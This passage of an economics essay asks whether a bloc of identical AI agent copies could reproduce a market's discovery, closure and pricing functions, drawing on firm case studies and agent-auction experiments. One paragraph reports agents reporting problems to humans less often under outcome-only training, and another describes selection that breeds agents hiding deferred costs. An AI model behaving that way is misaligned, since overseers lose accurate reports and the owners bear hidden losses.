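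A bloc could copy the way a market tests guesses, where somebody with an unusual idea needs only one backer. If twenty funders judge a good idea separately, and each has a 10% chance of recognising that it is good, the chance that at least one backs it is 88%. Bad ideas get more chances too. If each funder accepts a bad idea 2% of the time, the chance that at least one of the twenty backs it is about a third. A bloc could get the same effect without twenty owners by giving twenty copies a budget each and letting any of them say yes without asking the others.

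The bloc could also run trials in parallel. Suppose that different ways of running a bakery vary in cost, typically by 10% either side of the average. The better of two methods picked at random would be 5.6% cheaper than the average method, on average, and the best of ten would be 15% cheaper. A chain of forty bakeries could try ten methods in ten branches and then switch every branch to the best one. The best method would spread more slowly among separate owners, because the owner who has it has a reason to keep it secret. These calculations assume that the funders' judgements are independent of each other, and that the methods' costs are too. Copies that tend to make the same mistakes would gain less. For example, a correlation of 0.75 between the methods' costs would halve the gain from the trials.

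A bloc has more reason to experiment than separate owners do. Suppose the station branch could test whether commuters would buy rye bread, at a cost of about 50 in unsold loaves, and rye had a one in ten chance of earning an extra 260 over the next year. The owner of a single shop would expect to gain only 26, so they wouldn't run the trial. If twenty branches of a chain could use the answer, the expected gain would be 520.

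The bloc can test guesses without separate owners, but it needs many copies that are free to spend resources on ideas the centre thinks are poor, and it needs a way to stop the ones that fail.

### Closing what doesn't work

A firm that keeps spending more than it earns eventually has to close, without any official deciding that it should. János Kornai (1986), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, calls a firm's budget constraint soft when the firm expects somebody else, typically the state, to cover its overspending through subsidies, tax exemptions or easy credit. The constraint is softer when rescue is more likely. Firms with soft constraints respond less to prices and waste more. Kornai (2014), in *The soft budget constraint*, criticises applying the idea only to loss-making socialist firms and argues that the same thing happens in many kinds of organisation. A bloc's units all draw on the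 same resources, so their budget constraints are soft unless the bloc hardens them.

Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, explain why a lender might rescue a bad project. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that every project needs 100 to start. Good projects return 130 after a year. Bad projects return nothing by then, but will return 120 if the lender puts in another 100. The first 100 is already gone, so the lender pays again to get the 120, and loses 80 overall. People with bad projects apply because they expect to be rescued. Dewatripont and Maskin show that splitting credit among many lenders can commit them not to pay twice, which discourages such people from applying. However, these lenders care too much about quick returns.

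In a bloc, a copy that knew its project was bad wouldn't propose it. If it thought the project was good and turned out to be wrong, putting in the second 100 would be the right decision. The bloc can therefore rescue projects without encouraging bad ones, and it can wait for slow ones. Maskin and Xu (2001), in *Soft budget constraint theories*, also treat the soft budget constraint as a commitment problem, and link it to the lack of innovation in centralised economies. *Soft Budget Constraints and State Capitalism* adds that officials keep failing state firms afloat instead of privatising them because selling would mean recognising the loss and admitting their own failure. A copy wouldn't have this motive, because it would have no career to protect.

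A shared goal does not supply the information that closures provide. In the exchange on Dai's post, Shah objected that divisions of one organisation survive or fail together, so nobody can learn from watching which companies succeed and which fail, though he guessed that this loss of information would be small. Dai replied that each division could still have its own profit and loss account. The organisation could close a division that made losses unless it benefited the others by more than it lost, though Dai admitted that this might be tricky to judge. Shah then explained that he had imagined each division becoming a monopoly in its own area, which would leave the organisation with nothing to replace a bad one with, but he wasn't sure that this would happen.

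The bloc seems likely to have only one division for each job in the industries that matter most to Dai's argument. Dai expects large organisations to win partly because one producer can spread fixed costs more widely than two, which is also a reason not to run two divisions that do the same job. Dai also wants divisions to charge each other the marginal cost, which can make their accounts nearly useless as a test of how well they perform. Suppose a division runs the chain's only cold store, which costs 1,000 a day plus 2 for each pallet. At the efficient price of 2 a pallet, the division loses 1,000 every day, and that loss doesn't show whether the store is a good one. The branches can honestly report how much worse off they would be without it, but they can't say whether a different design would cost only 700 a day. To find out, the bloc would have to build a second store or look at what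 outsiders charge, which gets harder as it takes over more of the economy.

Whoever reviews the accounts also has to assess whole operations rather than single purchases. Williamson describes how firms keep an uneconomic workshop alive by replacing its machines one at a time. Suppose a workshop has five machines, one of which wears out each year and costs 60 to replace. The workshop saves the firm 50 a year compared with buying from outside. Each replacement looks worthwhile, because the machine will last five years, in which time the workshop will save 250. But the workshop needs a new machine every year, so the firm pays 60 a year to save 50. Williamson blames managers who don't want to abolish their own jobs. An AI copy without that motive could make the same mistake if it handled one request at a time.

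### Knowing when to override

The second premise is that the centre can override a unit wherever this would benefit the shared goal, which requires the centre to know where that is. Suppose a branch makes a decision and the centre considers an alternative. Because the centre knows less about the branch, its alternative is on average 100 worse. The difference typically varies by 100 around that average, so the centre's alternative is better in 16% of cases. The centre has to estimate the difference, and its estimate is typically wrong by 100. If the difference and the estimation error both follow bell curves, the results are as follows.

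| When the centre overrides | Share of decisions | Average gain per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0 |
| Whenever its alternative looks better | 24% | −2.0 |
| Only when its alternative looks at least 100 better | 8% | +2.5 |
| Whenever its alternative really is better | 16% | +8.3 |

A centre that trusts its estimates does worse than one that never intervenes, because when its alternative looks better, the estimate is often too favourable. The centre does best if it allows for this by intervening only when its alternative looks at least 100 better. It then gains less than a third of the 8.3 it could gain with perfect knowledge, and it has to examine every decision. If examining a decision takes resources worth more than 2.5, the centre should leave the branches alone. The option to intervene doesn't hurt a centre that judges its own errors correctly, but it may not be worth much.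 If the centre knew everything the branches know, as *What fully automated firms will look like* expects, it could gain the full 8.3.

Branches can reduce the work by referring only decisions that affect other branches to the centre. Shadow prices help them recognise the simpler cases, such as when a branch wants flour that another branch needs more. Other cases are harder to notice, and the agents that Li and colleagues tested often failed to mention facts that turned out to matter to the rest of the group.

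The centre also has to avoid intervening without good reason. Williamson thought that every organisation has a propensity to manage. Managers use the organisation's resources to pursue their own aims, and they overrate their ability to handle complicated problems. A shared goal removes only the first of these tendencies. Williamson's remedy was for the firm to refuse mergers that promise little, since it can predict that it will meddle afterwards. A bloc could take a less drastic approach by cancelling one in ten of its planned overrides at random, comparing the results with those of the overrides it carried out, and raising its threshold for intervening if the overrides weren't helping.

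One recent study found that frequent intervention may do good. In *More on Selective Intervention*, the management scholar Nicolai Foss describes research with three colleagues on 528 units of a European financial company in 13 countries. Units that reported frequent intervention by headquarters carried out its strategy more fully. The study relied on surveys and measured whether units carried out the strategy, not whether the strategy was good. Foss suggests that interventions do less harm when they are frequent and visible, because people then know what to expect. Predictability would matter in a bloc too, although for a different reason. A branch that can't predict the centre's decisions may order rye flour for a loaf that the centre is about to cancel.

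### Which costs of a market come back

A bloc that copies a market takes on some of its costs. Hayek granted that the cost of discovery through competition is considerable, but some of a market's costs come from having separate owners rather than from competition.

Mark-ups are an example. Suppose a mill produces the flour for a loaf at a cost of 2, and a bakery turns it into bread at no further cost. At a price of 6 the bakery sells 4 loaves, and each increase of 1 in the price loses one sale. An owner of both businesses would charge 6 and earn 16. If the businesses have separate owners, each adds its own mark-up. The mill does best by charging the bakery 6, and the bakery then does best by charging customers 8. The bakery sells only 2 loaves and the two businesses together earn 12, so separate ownership leaves both the customers and the owners worse off.

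Inside a bloc the mill can charge 2. But if the centre tells both units to act as separate firms would, they will charge 6 and 8. The centre therefore has to change the pricing rule for everything that units with market power sell to each other. This is a much bigger intervention than the rare ones in Hanson's model, and it makes the accounts harder to read.

Hold-up also disappears among copies. Crémer retells an example from the economists Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian, in which oil must get from a desert well to a refinery. Suppose a pipeline costs 100 to build and will add 150 to the value of the oil. Unlike a ship, which its owner could take elsewhere, the pipeline has no other use once it is built, so the refinery can refuse to pay more than 75. An investor who foresees this won't build it. Copies would build the pipeline whenever it was worth more than it cost,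 because neither side would threaten the other.

| Cost in a market | In a bloc that copies the market |
|---|---|
| Several units doing the same job | Returns wherever the bloc needs a comparison |
| Preparing and judging bids | Returns, though the bids would be honest |
| Keeping separate accounts | Returns, with no need to guard against fraud |
| Losses when a failed unit closes | Returns, though others can use what the unit learned |
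| Mark-ups on top of mark-ups | Disappears if units charge each other marginal cost |
| Hold-up over specialised equipment | Disappears |
| Hiding methods, costs and valuations | Disappears |

When the bloc copies the market, it can also choose how much of each of the market's costs, such as duplication, to bear. For example, it might run two cold stores for a year and then close the one with the worse design, whereas competing owners would keep both open as long as each store covered its running costs.

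### Units selected for their own profit

The table assumes that units keep sharing the bloc's goal while the bloc judges them by their profits. In the exchange about Dai's post, Shah thought that AI services each optimised for a particular task would probably have principal-agent problems with one another, and Dai agreed. Copies of one system start with the same goal, but an internal market could cause their goals to diverge.

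If the centre uses the accounts only to close a unit and give its copies other work, their goals don't change. Their goals could change if the bloc trains its agents on their units' profits, or keeps duplicating the agents from the most profitable units along with everything they have learned. It then selects for whatever made those units profitable, which will include good baking but may also include neglecting upkeep. Suppose a branch can save 30 this year by skipping upkeep, which will cost the chain 50 next year. On this year's accounts, the branch looks 30 better than an equally good one that looks after its ovens. After a few rounds of such selection, the chain could be full of agents that neglect upkeep, much like Williamson's manager who ran the machines too hard.

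Zarov and colleagues found that copies of one model did not reliably cooperate once each had its own payoff. Training that rewarded only the organisation's results also coincided with the agents reporting problems to humans less often. Neither result comes from an internal market, so they are indirect evidence that agents' behaviour can drift towards what training rewards when their owner wants something broader.

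The bloc could reward every agent for the profit of the whole chain, as Avalon's training did for its small organisations, but in a large chain an agent would learn very little about whether its own work had helped. It could instead reward each unit for the difference it makes to total profit. That would require estimating how the other units would have done without it, the sort of calculation Nisan and Segal describe for keeping separate owners honest. A third option is for the centre to take the best branch's recipes and schedules, check that they don't depend on neglected ovens, and give them to the agents without changing their weights. This protects the shared goal, but the chain learns only what the best branch can put into words.

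## Internal markets tried in firms and in AI systems

Several companies have set up markets among their own units, and researchers have recently set up markets among language-model agents. The managers of the company units had careers and bonuses to protect, so to apply the company cases to a bloc, we have to separate the problems caused by those interests from the problems that would have arisen anyway.

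### Google's auctions of computing capacity

Google let its engineering teams buy and sell computing capacity in an experiment that Stokely, Winget and colleagues (2009), in *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters*, describe. The teams traded long-term rights to processors, memory and disk space in particular clusters, which are groups of machines in one place. Each team had a budget of internal dollars, and an auction had about 100 bidders and 100 separate resources. It worked as follows:

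1. A team entered the bundles that would suit it equally well, such as the same mix of processors, memory and disk in any of three clusters, and the most it would pay. Teams with capacity to sell entered the least they would accept.
2. Google set a starting price for each resource, which was higher in more crowded clusters.
3. A program found each team's cheapest bundle at those prices, and dropped the team if even that bundle exceeded its limit.
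4. Wherever teams wanted more than was available, the program raised the price. It then repeated the third step until there were no shortages.

Google had run six of these auctions by the time of the paper. In the completed trades, most bids were for capacity in underused clusters and most offers came from crowded ones. The starting prices encouraged this pattern, so the result shows that teams responded to prices, but not that the auction found a good allocation. The auction stops at the first prices it reaches that leave no shortage, without searching for the best allocation. Stokely and colleagues report significant improvements in how fully Google used its machines but give no before-and-after figures, and six auctions are too few to show whether such a market lasts.

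The prices did reveal that teams differed in how much engineering work a move would take, which head office didn't know. Some large teams sold their capacity in crowded clusters and moved, while others paid a large premium to stay. A bloc would have the same problem, because the copy that looks after a program knows best how hard that program would be to move.

The teams' separate interests caused other difficulties. Some buyers entered very low bids, hoping nobody would compete. As price differences between clusters grew, teams found ways to profit from one auction to the next, and Google redesigned its budgeting to discourage hoarding and overestimating. Copies with a shared goal would do none of this, and they wouldn't need budgets. In Google's auctions, a team could win because it had a larger budget rather than a better use for the machines. A copy could bid according to how much the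 capacity would add to the shared goal.

Markets for computing have tended not to last. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues observe in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* that new projects of this kind appear every few years but that the idea has not caught on. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* describes two working auctions for shared research machines in which some users would not or could not accept the uncertainty of bidding. The organisers added a fixed price, higher than the usual auction price, at which these users could get machines immediately. A bloc would not mind if one unit's luck varied, as long as the total was good. But even with a shared goal, a unit with a deadline loses something if it can't find out until the auction whether it will have machines.

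### Oticon's market in projects

Oticon, a Danish maker of hearing aids, created a market in projects. Its share of the world market had fallen from 15% in 1979 to 7% by the end of 1987. In August 1991 its chief executive, Lars Kolind, replaced the departments at headquarters with what he called the "spaghetti organization". *Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids* (Foss, 2003) examines how it worked and why the company partly abandoned it.

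Any employee could propose a project, and a committee readily approved proposals and reviewed each project every three months. Project leaders advertised on an electronic bulletin board, employees chose which projects to join, and the leaders negotiated the employees' pay. Each employee had to take on at least three jobs, two of them outside their main skill. Projects competed for people and for the committee's approval, but they did not charge one another, so the work itself had no price.

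The results looked excellent. Oticon halved the time it took to develop a product, and launched 15 new products after several years with none. Its profit margin rose from 1.8% in 1991 to 17.9% in 1994. Some of the new products grew out of earlier work. A few people had been working on hearing aids worn inside the ear since 1979, though around 1980 most of the company's managers and developers expected them to fail commercially. The new organisation revived these shelved projects.

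From about 1996 Oticon nevertheless moved back to a more conventional structure. Foss blames top managers, who had handed decisions to the projects but kept, and used, the right to take them back. In his view this damaged employees' motivation, and the new structure was partly an attempt to repair it. Loss of motivation is the usual objection to selective intervention, but it wouldn't apply to copies that wanted the project to succeed regardless of who made the final decision.

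Foss relied mainly on written accounts and a few interviews, and deliberately pursued one interpretation, so his study can't show how much of the reversal that interpretation explains. Revenue growth doesn't settle the question either. It was about 18% a year from 1991 to 1996 and about 20% a year from 1996 to 1999, but the later sales included products that the project market had helped to create.

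A bloc could copy the bulletin board and the free choice of projects quite easily. The revived hearing-aid projects suggest that the main gain came from letting people find and use knowledge the old departments had ignored. That would help even if everyone shared one goal.

### Sears

Sears, an American retail group, went much further with separate accounts. The investor Edward Lampert, who controlled the company, reorganised it in 2008 into about thirty units, each with its own president, board and profit statement. Mina Kimes (2013) described the results in *Bloomberg Businessweek* after interviewing more than 40 former executives. Lampert expected the whole company to do better if the unit heads acted selfishly. Their bonuses depended on their own units' profits, and the units had to bargain with one another for services and space in the company's advertising.

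In one of Kimes's examples, the appliances unit had to pay a fee to the unit that owned Kenmore, the company's own brand, so it gave outside brands more prominent places in the shops than Kenmore machines. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a Kenmore fridge earns the company 100, of which 30 goes to the brand unit, and that an outside fridge earns 80. The appliances unit gets 70 from the Kenmore fridge and 80 from the outside one, so it sells the outside one and the company earns 20 less. In another example, the clothing unit cut its shop staff because it expected staff from other departments to fill in.

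Nearly all of this trouble came from separate interests, which Lampert had largely created with the bonuses. Copies that wanted the highest profit for all of Sears would sell the Kenmore fridge. The scheme's overall damage is harder to judge, because Sears's sales were already falling before 2008 and the company, which went bankrupt in 2018, also faced strong competition from Walmart and online shops.

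### Programs that pay one another

Miller and Drexler's *Incentive Engineering* (1988) proposed that programs in a computer should rent storage at prices set by auction. Each program would pay its rent from fees it charged the programs that relied on it. A program that no others needed would run out of money and lose its storage, so nobody would have to decide what to delete.

In the 1990s the computer scientist Eric Baum built a learning system called Hayek, after the economist. It consisted of simple rules that bid for the right to act, and each winner paid its bid to the rule that had acted before it. Suppose that solving a problem earns 100. A planner pays 10 to go first. An executor pays the planner 30 to take over, and a verifier pays the executor 50, submits the answer and receives the 100. The planner and the executor each gain 20, and the verifier gains 50. If the plan is so bad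 that no other agent bids to continue it, the planner loses its 10.

These payments help identify whose work was useful, which is hard to do when training uses one reward for a whole organisation. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds Baum's system with language-model agents. The agents share one model with fixed weights and differ only in their written instructions. Each agent has a fixed bid and pays regular rent. The system replaces bankrupt agents with corrected versions and makes slightly altered copies of the richest. A new agent bids slightly more than its competitors the first time it is eligible to act, so the system tries every new agent at least once.

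On a set of school mathematics problems, agents that could write only short answers improved from 15.9% correct to 57.0% in the best of several runs. Their average was 43.9%, below the 51.9% scored by a single agent with no such restriction.

On financial research questions, the economy averaged 52.5%, while a single agent with all the tools scored 45.0%. Qi and colleagues also ran the economy with parts missing. Without the auction, it still averaged 48.0%. The average fell to 26.0% without the corrected replacements for bankrupt agents, and to 33.5% without the copies of rich ones. Rewriting and replacing the instructions mattered much more than the bidding.

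This system is closer to a bloc than to a society of owners, because an agent cannot change its bid to enrich itself. The system uses an agent's wealth as a record for deciding which instructions to keep. A bloc could use such records without giving its agents a wish to be rich. But the payments can still mislead when an agent's harmful effects appear after the task is over, as with the bakery that skipped upkeep on its ovens.

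### Whether AI agents can price their own work

An auction of jobs works only if the bidders have some idea of what they can do and what it will cost. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested this with six models, all since surpassed by newer ones. Before each of 93 software-repair tasks, each model read the problem and estimated its chance of solving it in one attempt and how many tokens the attempt would use.

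| Model | Stated chance of success | Actual success rate | Estimated tokens | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

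The models were about equally able but differed greatly in confidence, and all of them underestimated how many tokens the tasks would take. Only the two Claude models forecast success better than a baseline that gave every task the average success rate as its probability.

These errors have a large effect on bids. In Fradkin and Krishnan's simulated auction, a buyer offers a random price between $0 and $1, and the model takes the job if the price covers its expected costs, including a $2 penalty for failure. Ignoring token costs, a model that expects to succeed with probability p breaks even at a price of 2(1 − p)/p. At its average stated chance of success, GPT-5.2 would need $1.16, more than any buyer offers, although at its actual success rate it would need only $0.48. Gemini would accept $0.15. GPT-5.2 won 5.4% of the auctions and Gemini 84.6%. The researchers calculated the bids from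 the models' own forecasts, so the problem came from models misjudging their chances, not from dishonesty, and a bloc would have it too.

Fradkin and Krishnan then told each model how it had done on the other tasks and how over- or underconfident it had been. The typical gap between stated confidence and results fell from 10.7 percentage points to 6.2, but average profits in the auction hardly changed. The models had corrected their general level of confidence but had not become much better at predicting which tasks they would fail.

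The researchers also used bidding to assign real work. Six models bid on 50 of the tasks, and if the winner failed, a different model made the second attempt.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Market, first run | 29 |
| Market, repeated under the same conditions | 23 |
| Market, with models told their own records | 28 |
| One model assigns the tasks | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 does everything, with up to two attempts | 24 |

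Two runs of the same market differed by six tasks, more than either run differed from the central assigner, so the test can't show which arrangement is better. Giving GPT-5.2 better tools made a bigger difference than any of these choices. With an interactive environment where it could run tests and revise its work, it solved 37 of the 50 tasks by itself.

Rohit Krishnan then ran a smaller test, reported in *Why Coase needs Hayek* (Strange Loop Canon, May 2026). On 15 tasks in coding, reasoning and writing, a market of three models scored 7.2 out of 10 and cost $1.34. One strong model working alone also scored 7.2 but cost $1.69. In a third setup, a manager model split the work among three workers and had the result criticised and revised. This setup scored 6.7 and cost $5.33.

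The market's lead came from the reasoning tasks, where it scored 7.1 and the other two arrangements scored just over 5. On these tasks, a second model could try after the first failed. A manager could also have ordered a second attempt, so the advantage may come more from retrying than from bidding. On coding, working alone did best, and 4 of the market's 15 attempts drew no bids. There were few tasks, and the manager did far more work on each, so this is weaker evidence than the MarketBench trial, which had no clear winner.

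### Auctions that pass a task from agent to agent

Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, combined Baum's payments with agents that learn how to bid. Each agent buys the unfinished task from the previous one, works on it and sells it on. Each agent has a small neural network that learns from experience what the task is worth at that stage and how far below that value to bid to make a profit. These agents are meant to be selfish, so the experiment is about market-coordinated pluralism, but it also helps show what a bloc could do differently.

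One test used translators who each knew two languages. Finishing a job earned $1. Translating directly from French to English cost $0.50, while going through Spanish cost $0.02. With one translator per language pair, the market collapsed. The Spanish–English translator was the only possible buyer of a Spanish text, so it learned to bid almost nothing. The French–Spanish translator then couldn't cover its costs and dropped out, which left earlier translators with fewer buyers, and the failure spread back along the chain. With two translators per pair, each with slightly different costs, the market found the cheaper route under two of the four methods of learning to bid. With four translators per pair, it found that route under all four methods.

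This failure came entirely from separate interests. A copy would report what the Spanish text was worth, even if nobody else could use it. Gemp and colleagues also tried an auction in which the buyer has no reason to understate its bid, because it pays only the second-highest bid while the seller receives the highest. With one bidder, the organiser had to contribute as much as $0.88 per sale, a subsidy they consider unacceptable for a real marketplace. In a bloc these payments would only be entries in a record, so the subsidy would cost nothing. The bloc could therefore run such a chain with one agent at each step, though it would have no other agent to compare each one with.

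The other tests compared the market with a single controller, an AI agent that chooses each step itself. In one, the agents had to answer questions from four separate collections of documents, and in another they had to find two useful paragraphs among ten.

| Test | Arrangement | Success | Cost per task, in cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document collections | Market | 73.4% | 0.102 |
| Document collections | Controller using the same model | 48.4% | 0.035 |
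| Document collections | Controller using a stronger model | 78.8% | 1.060 |
| Ten paragraphs | Market | 85.0% | 0.344 |
| Ten paragraphs | Controller using the same model | 84.8% | 0.042 |
| Ten paragraphs | Controller using a stronger model | 91.2% | 1.677 |

On the document collections, the market came close to the stronger model at about a tenth of the cost. But the result depended on how the agents learned to bid, and with a different standard method the market solved only 40.0%. The agents had also learned their bids over many tasks, while the controllers had no such training.

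The market relied on a central model, called the assessor, which read the work so far and scored how relevant each agent was at that moment. The agents based their bids on these scores, so the market was less decentralised than it looks. The assessor accounted for nearly half of the market's costs in the first test and over 90% in the second.

A third test used bidding to decide when to stop working on difficult mathematics problems. One agent bid to submit the current answer and others bid to improve it, so the group did another round of work only when some agent valued improving the answer more than submitting it. The market solved 74.8% of the problems, compared with 72.6% for a model instructed to make the same choices, with about the same amount of extra work. A bloc could use bids to decide how much computing to give each problem. But the market could run only one step at a time, so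 these tests don't show how well bidding would work when many agents work in parallel.

### What identical copies know that others don't

In his essay, Krishnan argues that markets work for people because each person has local information that a price can draw out, whereas models are "effectively the same" each time they start. He expects markets to become necessary once models specialise or keep learning as they work. MarketBench answers a similar objection by arguing that nobody can fully predict how a model will do on a particular task, even when everyone can examine it, and that besides its model, an agent has tools, instructions and a history that outsiders may not see.

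The first answer is weak for a bloc. If ten copies read the same description of a job, each can estimate its chance of success, but so can the copy at the centre. Their bids would differ only by chance, so the centre would learn nothing from an auction that it couldn't estimate itself. Records of past results could improve its estimates further. The models in MarketBench forecast better when they knew their own records, and since the copies are the same model, each copy's results are evidence about all of them. A bloc can therefore gather knowledge of what its copies can do at the centre more easily than separate owners, who have reasons to keep such records private.

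The second answer is stronger, because copies stop being identical as soon as they start working. A copy that has spent an hour on a fault knows which explanations it has ruled out and roughly how much work is left. In *Economy of Minds*, everything the agents learned was in their instructions, so any other copy could have read it. But a bloc with thousands of agents can't have every copy read everything the others know, so a bid can be a useful summary of what a copy knows.

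Suppose the bakery chain has one repair crew and auctions its time. The copy at the station branch knows that the 7.40 train isn't running, so it expects a quiet morning and bids more for an early visit. The crew goes there, and the kitchen never needs to hear about the train. Bidding also makes each copy answer a definite question, which may bring out facts it would not have thought to mention. However, the bid reflects only how the cancellation affects the timing of the repair. If the cancellation also affects flour deliveries to three other branches, the copy at the station still has to tell them about it.

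When bidders are exact copies with the same information, the highest and second-highest bids are equal, so the winner pays what the job is worth to it and makes no profit. Gemp and colleagues point out that separate owners would then have no reason to take part, and that no owner would want rivals to have copies of its agent. A bloc's copies don't need a profit to take part, and equal bids pass the full value of each step back to the agent that made it possible, without a subsidy.

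## How much advantage is left against owners who trade

The market among translators collapsed because each agent wanted its own profit. A bloc's copies would have kept it going, but avoiding such losses gives the bloc an advantage only while separate owners still suffer them. Nobody has measured how large these losses are for AI agents with different owners. The closest figures come from companies run by people.

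### What the boundary between firms costs

A company's accounts don't show what it saves by dealing with itself instead of with outsiders. In *How Wide Is the Firm Border?* (2019), Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues inferred the saving from where American firms send their goods. Plants ship less to places further away, so if a plant ships as much to a distant plant of its own firm as to a nearby plant of another firm, the extra distance indicates what common ownership is worth. Using a 2007 survey of about 35,000 sites belonging to multi-site firms, they found that one more plant of the sender's firm in a postal area raised shipments there as much as a 60% cut in distance would.

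Part of this effect could arise because firms buy plants they already wanted to trade with. Atalay and colleagues therefore looked at plants that changed owners incidentally, as when one firm buys another for its car factories and gets a small lighting plant as well. In these cases, common ownership had about the same effect on trade as a 40% cut in distance.

In their model, the uncorrected estimate implies that supplying a plant of the same firm costs between 71% and 85% of what it costs to supply a stranger, depending on how much plants differ in productivity. Putting the merger-based estimate into the same formula gives about 77% to 88%, a saving of 12–23%.

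Firms nevertheless send most of their goods to outsiders, mainly because they own few of the possible customers. Earlier research by three of the same economists found that the median plant at the supplying end of a production chain sent less than 1% of its shipments to its own firm. The average destination had about 13 plants that could have used the goods, and hardly any belonged to the sender's firm. A bloc that owned a large part of the economy would have plants almost everywhere, so it could make the saving much more often than any existing firm.

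A shared goal would not account for the whole saving. Atalay and colleagues deliberately leave its cause open. A plant may find it easier to supply another plant in its firm because nobody haggles, and also because both use the same ordering software, which separate owners could agree to use too. But managers within a firm still have their own aims, so the firm gets only part of what a fully shared goal would bring.

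The gain from ending double mark-ups is easier to isolate. In the made-up example of the mill and the bakery, separate ownership raised the price of a loaf from 6 to 8, but real effects can be much smaller. In 2009 and 2010 Coca-Cola and PepsiCo bought some of the bottlers that turned their concentrate into drinks. Luco and Marshall (2020), in *The Competitive Impact of Vertical Integration by Multiproduct Firms*, compared price changes in areas where the local bottler was bought with those in areas where it wasn't. The two companies' own drinks became 0.8–1.2% cheaper, although some estimates are imprecise.

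The same bottlers also handled drinks for Dr Pepper Snapple, which stayed independent, and the prices of those drinks rose by 1.2–1.5%. A bottler that earns more on its own brands has a reason to steer customers away from the others, and so would a bloc that sold outsiders' goods alongside its own. Some of the bloc's gain would then come at the expense of its customers and suppliers rather than from lower costs.

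Another study seems to show a much larger gain. Until July 2011, when it bought the brand, General Mills sold Yoplait yogurt in the United States under licence from the brand's French owner and paid a share of its revenue as a royalty. A royalty raises prices because the seller bears the whole cost of an extra pot but keeps only part of what the customer pays. Luco and Marshall (2024), in *The Cost of an Inefficient Vertical Contract*, estimate that the royalty was 3–5% of revenue, that ending it cut Yoplait's prices by 1.95–3.3%, and that General Mills' profits rose by 9.3–15.7%.

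Most of that rise in profits looks like a transfer from the French owner. Yoplait's market share rose by 6.3% when its price fell by 1.95%. Under the textbook rule for the most profitable price, a seller whose customers respond that strongly earns about 31 cents on each dollar of sales. Keeping another 3 cents per dollar would raise its profit by nearly 10% even if nothing else changed. The same calculation, with rivals' prices held fixed, implies that the lower price itself raised the two companies' combined profit by well under 1%.

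The shipment study is therefore the better guide. If half of a bloc's costs go on supplies that it would otherwise buy from strangers, a saving of 12–23% on those supplies would lower its total costs by about 6–12%. An advantage of 10% is a reasonable guess on this basis, but only a guess, because it assumes that the saving on shipments of goods between plants also applies to everything else a bloc does.

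AI agents may also have different coordination costs from firms run by people. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that agents' main cost is often that of passing on context in a form that others can use. Its formula for this cost adds up six items:

- the time and tokens a message takes;
- the handoff from one agent to another;
- what gets lost when an agent shortens its message;
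- gradual changes in what terms mean;
- checking the result;
- governance.

A shared goal would reduce the last two but hardly affect the first four. If those four make up most of the total, a bloc of AI agents has a smaller advantage over separately owned agents than the figures for human firms suggest.

### AI also helps separate owners

A bloc's rivals would also use AI. If a thousand owners each staffed a company with loyal copies, nobody would need to monitor employees, and incentive costs would remain only in dealings between the companies. The owners would then lack only the bloc's unity across companies, which makes the strategy-stealing assumption easier to satisfy. Goldfarb cites an innovation contest in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it, which suggests that an owner may also have fewer people to coordinate. All this depends on the owners having AI about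 as good as the bloc's. Goldfarb thinks openly available models and competition between AI developers would help to ensure that.

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase explained that a firm does work itself when this costs less than finding, contracting with and supervising an outside supplier. Better technology lowers both costs, so it can lead firms to do either more or less of the work themselves. The table gives made-up coordination costs for goods that cost 100 to produce.

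| Scenario | Separate owners | Bloc | Bloc's advantage in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI improves coordination | 20 | 10 | 8.3% |
| Both costs fall by half | 10 | 5 | 4.5% |
| Owners' costs fall by three quarters, the bloc's by half | 5 | 5 | None |
| Owners' costs fall by half, the bloc's by nine tenths | 10 | 1 | 8.2% |

A bloc's cost advantage can't exceed what separate owners spend on coordination. If that falls to 5 for every 100 of other costs, even a bloc that coordinates at no cost is less than 5% cheaper. The bloc can therefore keep a large advantage only while its rivals' coordination costs stay high.

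Several economists expect the costs of trading between owners to fall sharply. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that AI agents will make it cheaper to search, communicate and write contracts. Agents could also make it easier to find out what people want, enforce agreements and check identities, so markets that are impractical now could become workable.

Royalties are an example of a cost that could fall. Luco and Marshall explain that firms share revenue, although this distorts prices, because an outsider can check revenue more easily than profit. An AI auditor that could read all of a licensee's accounts might make profit sharing practical. The licensee would then have no reason to charge too much, and neither company would have to buy the other. The mill and the bakery have a simpler solution, since the mill could sell flour at its cost of 2 and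 charge the bakery a fixed fee of 10. The bakery would then set the price of 6 that is best for both, and each would earn 2 more than under separate mark-ups. The main difficulty is agreeing on the fee, since the bakery has a reason to understate its sales.

Some firms might shrink as a result. *Going Headless?* (2026) considers companies that sell a complete AI product for one industry. Customers used to buy the complete product because combining parts from several suppliers usually cost more than the premium. If an agent can combine the parts, customers will pay less for those it can easily assemble. *The Headless Firm* (2026) adds that keeping a wide range of skills in one firm becomes more expensive as knowledge goes out of date faster. It predicts that the change will be uneven because some systems hold years of a customer's records and are expensive to replace. An outside supplier of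 such a system could exploit the customer, much as the refinery could exploit the owner of the pipeline.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) argues for larger firms on the grounds that the obstacles to firms' growth come from human nature, whereas AI agents can exchange information almost instantly and can be designed not to shirk. The point about shirking fits a bloc well, but the point about information is hard to reconcile with the overhead that Kim and colleagues found in teams of agents with a common task.

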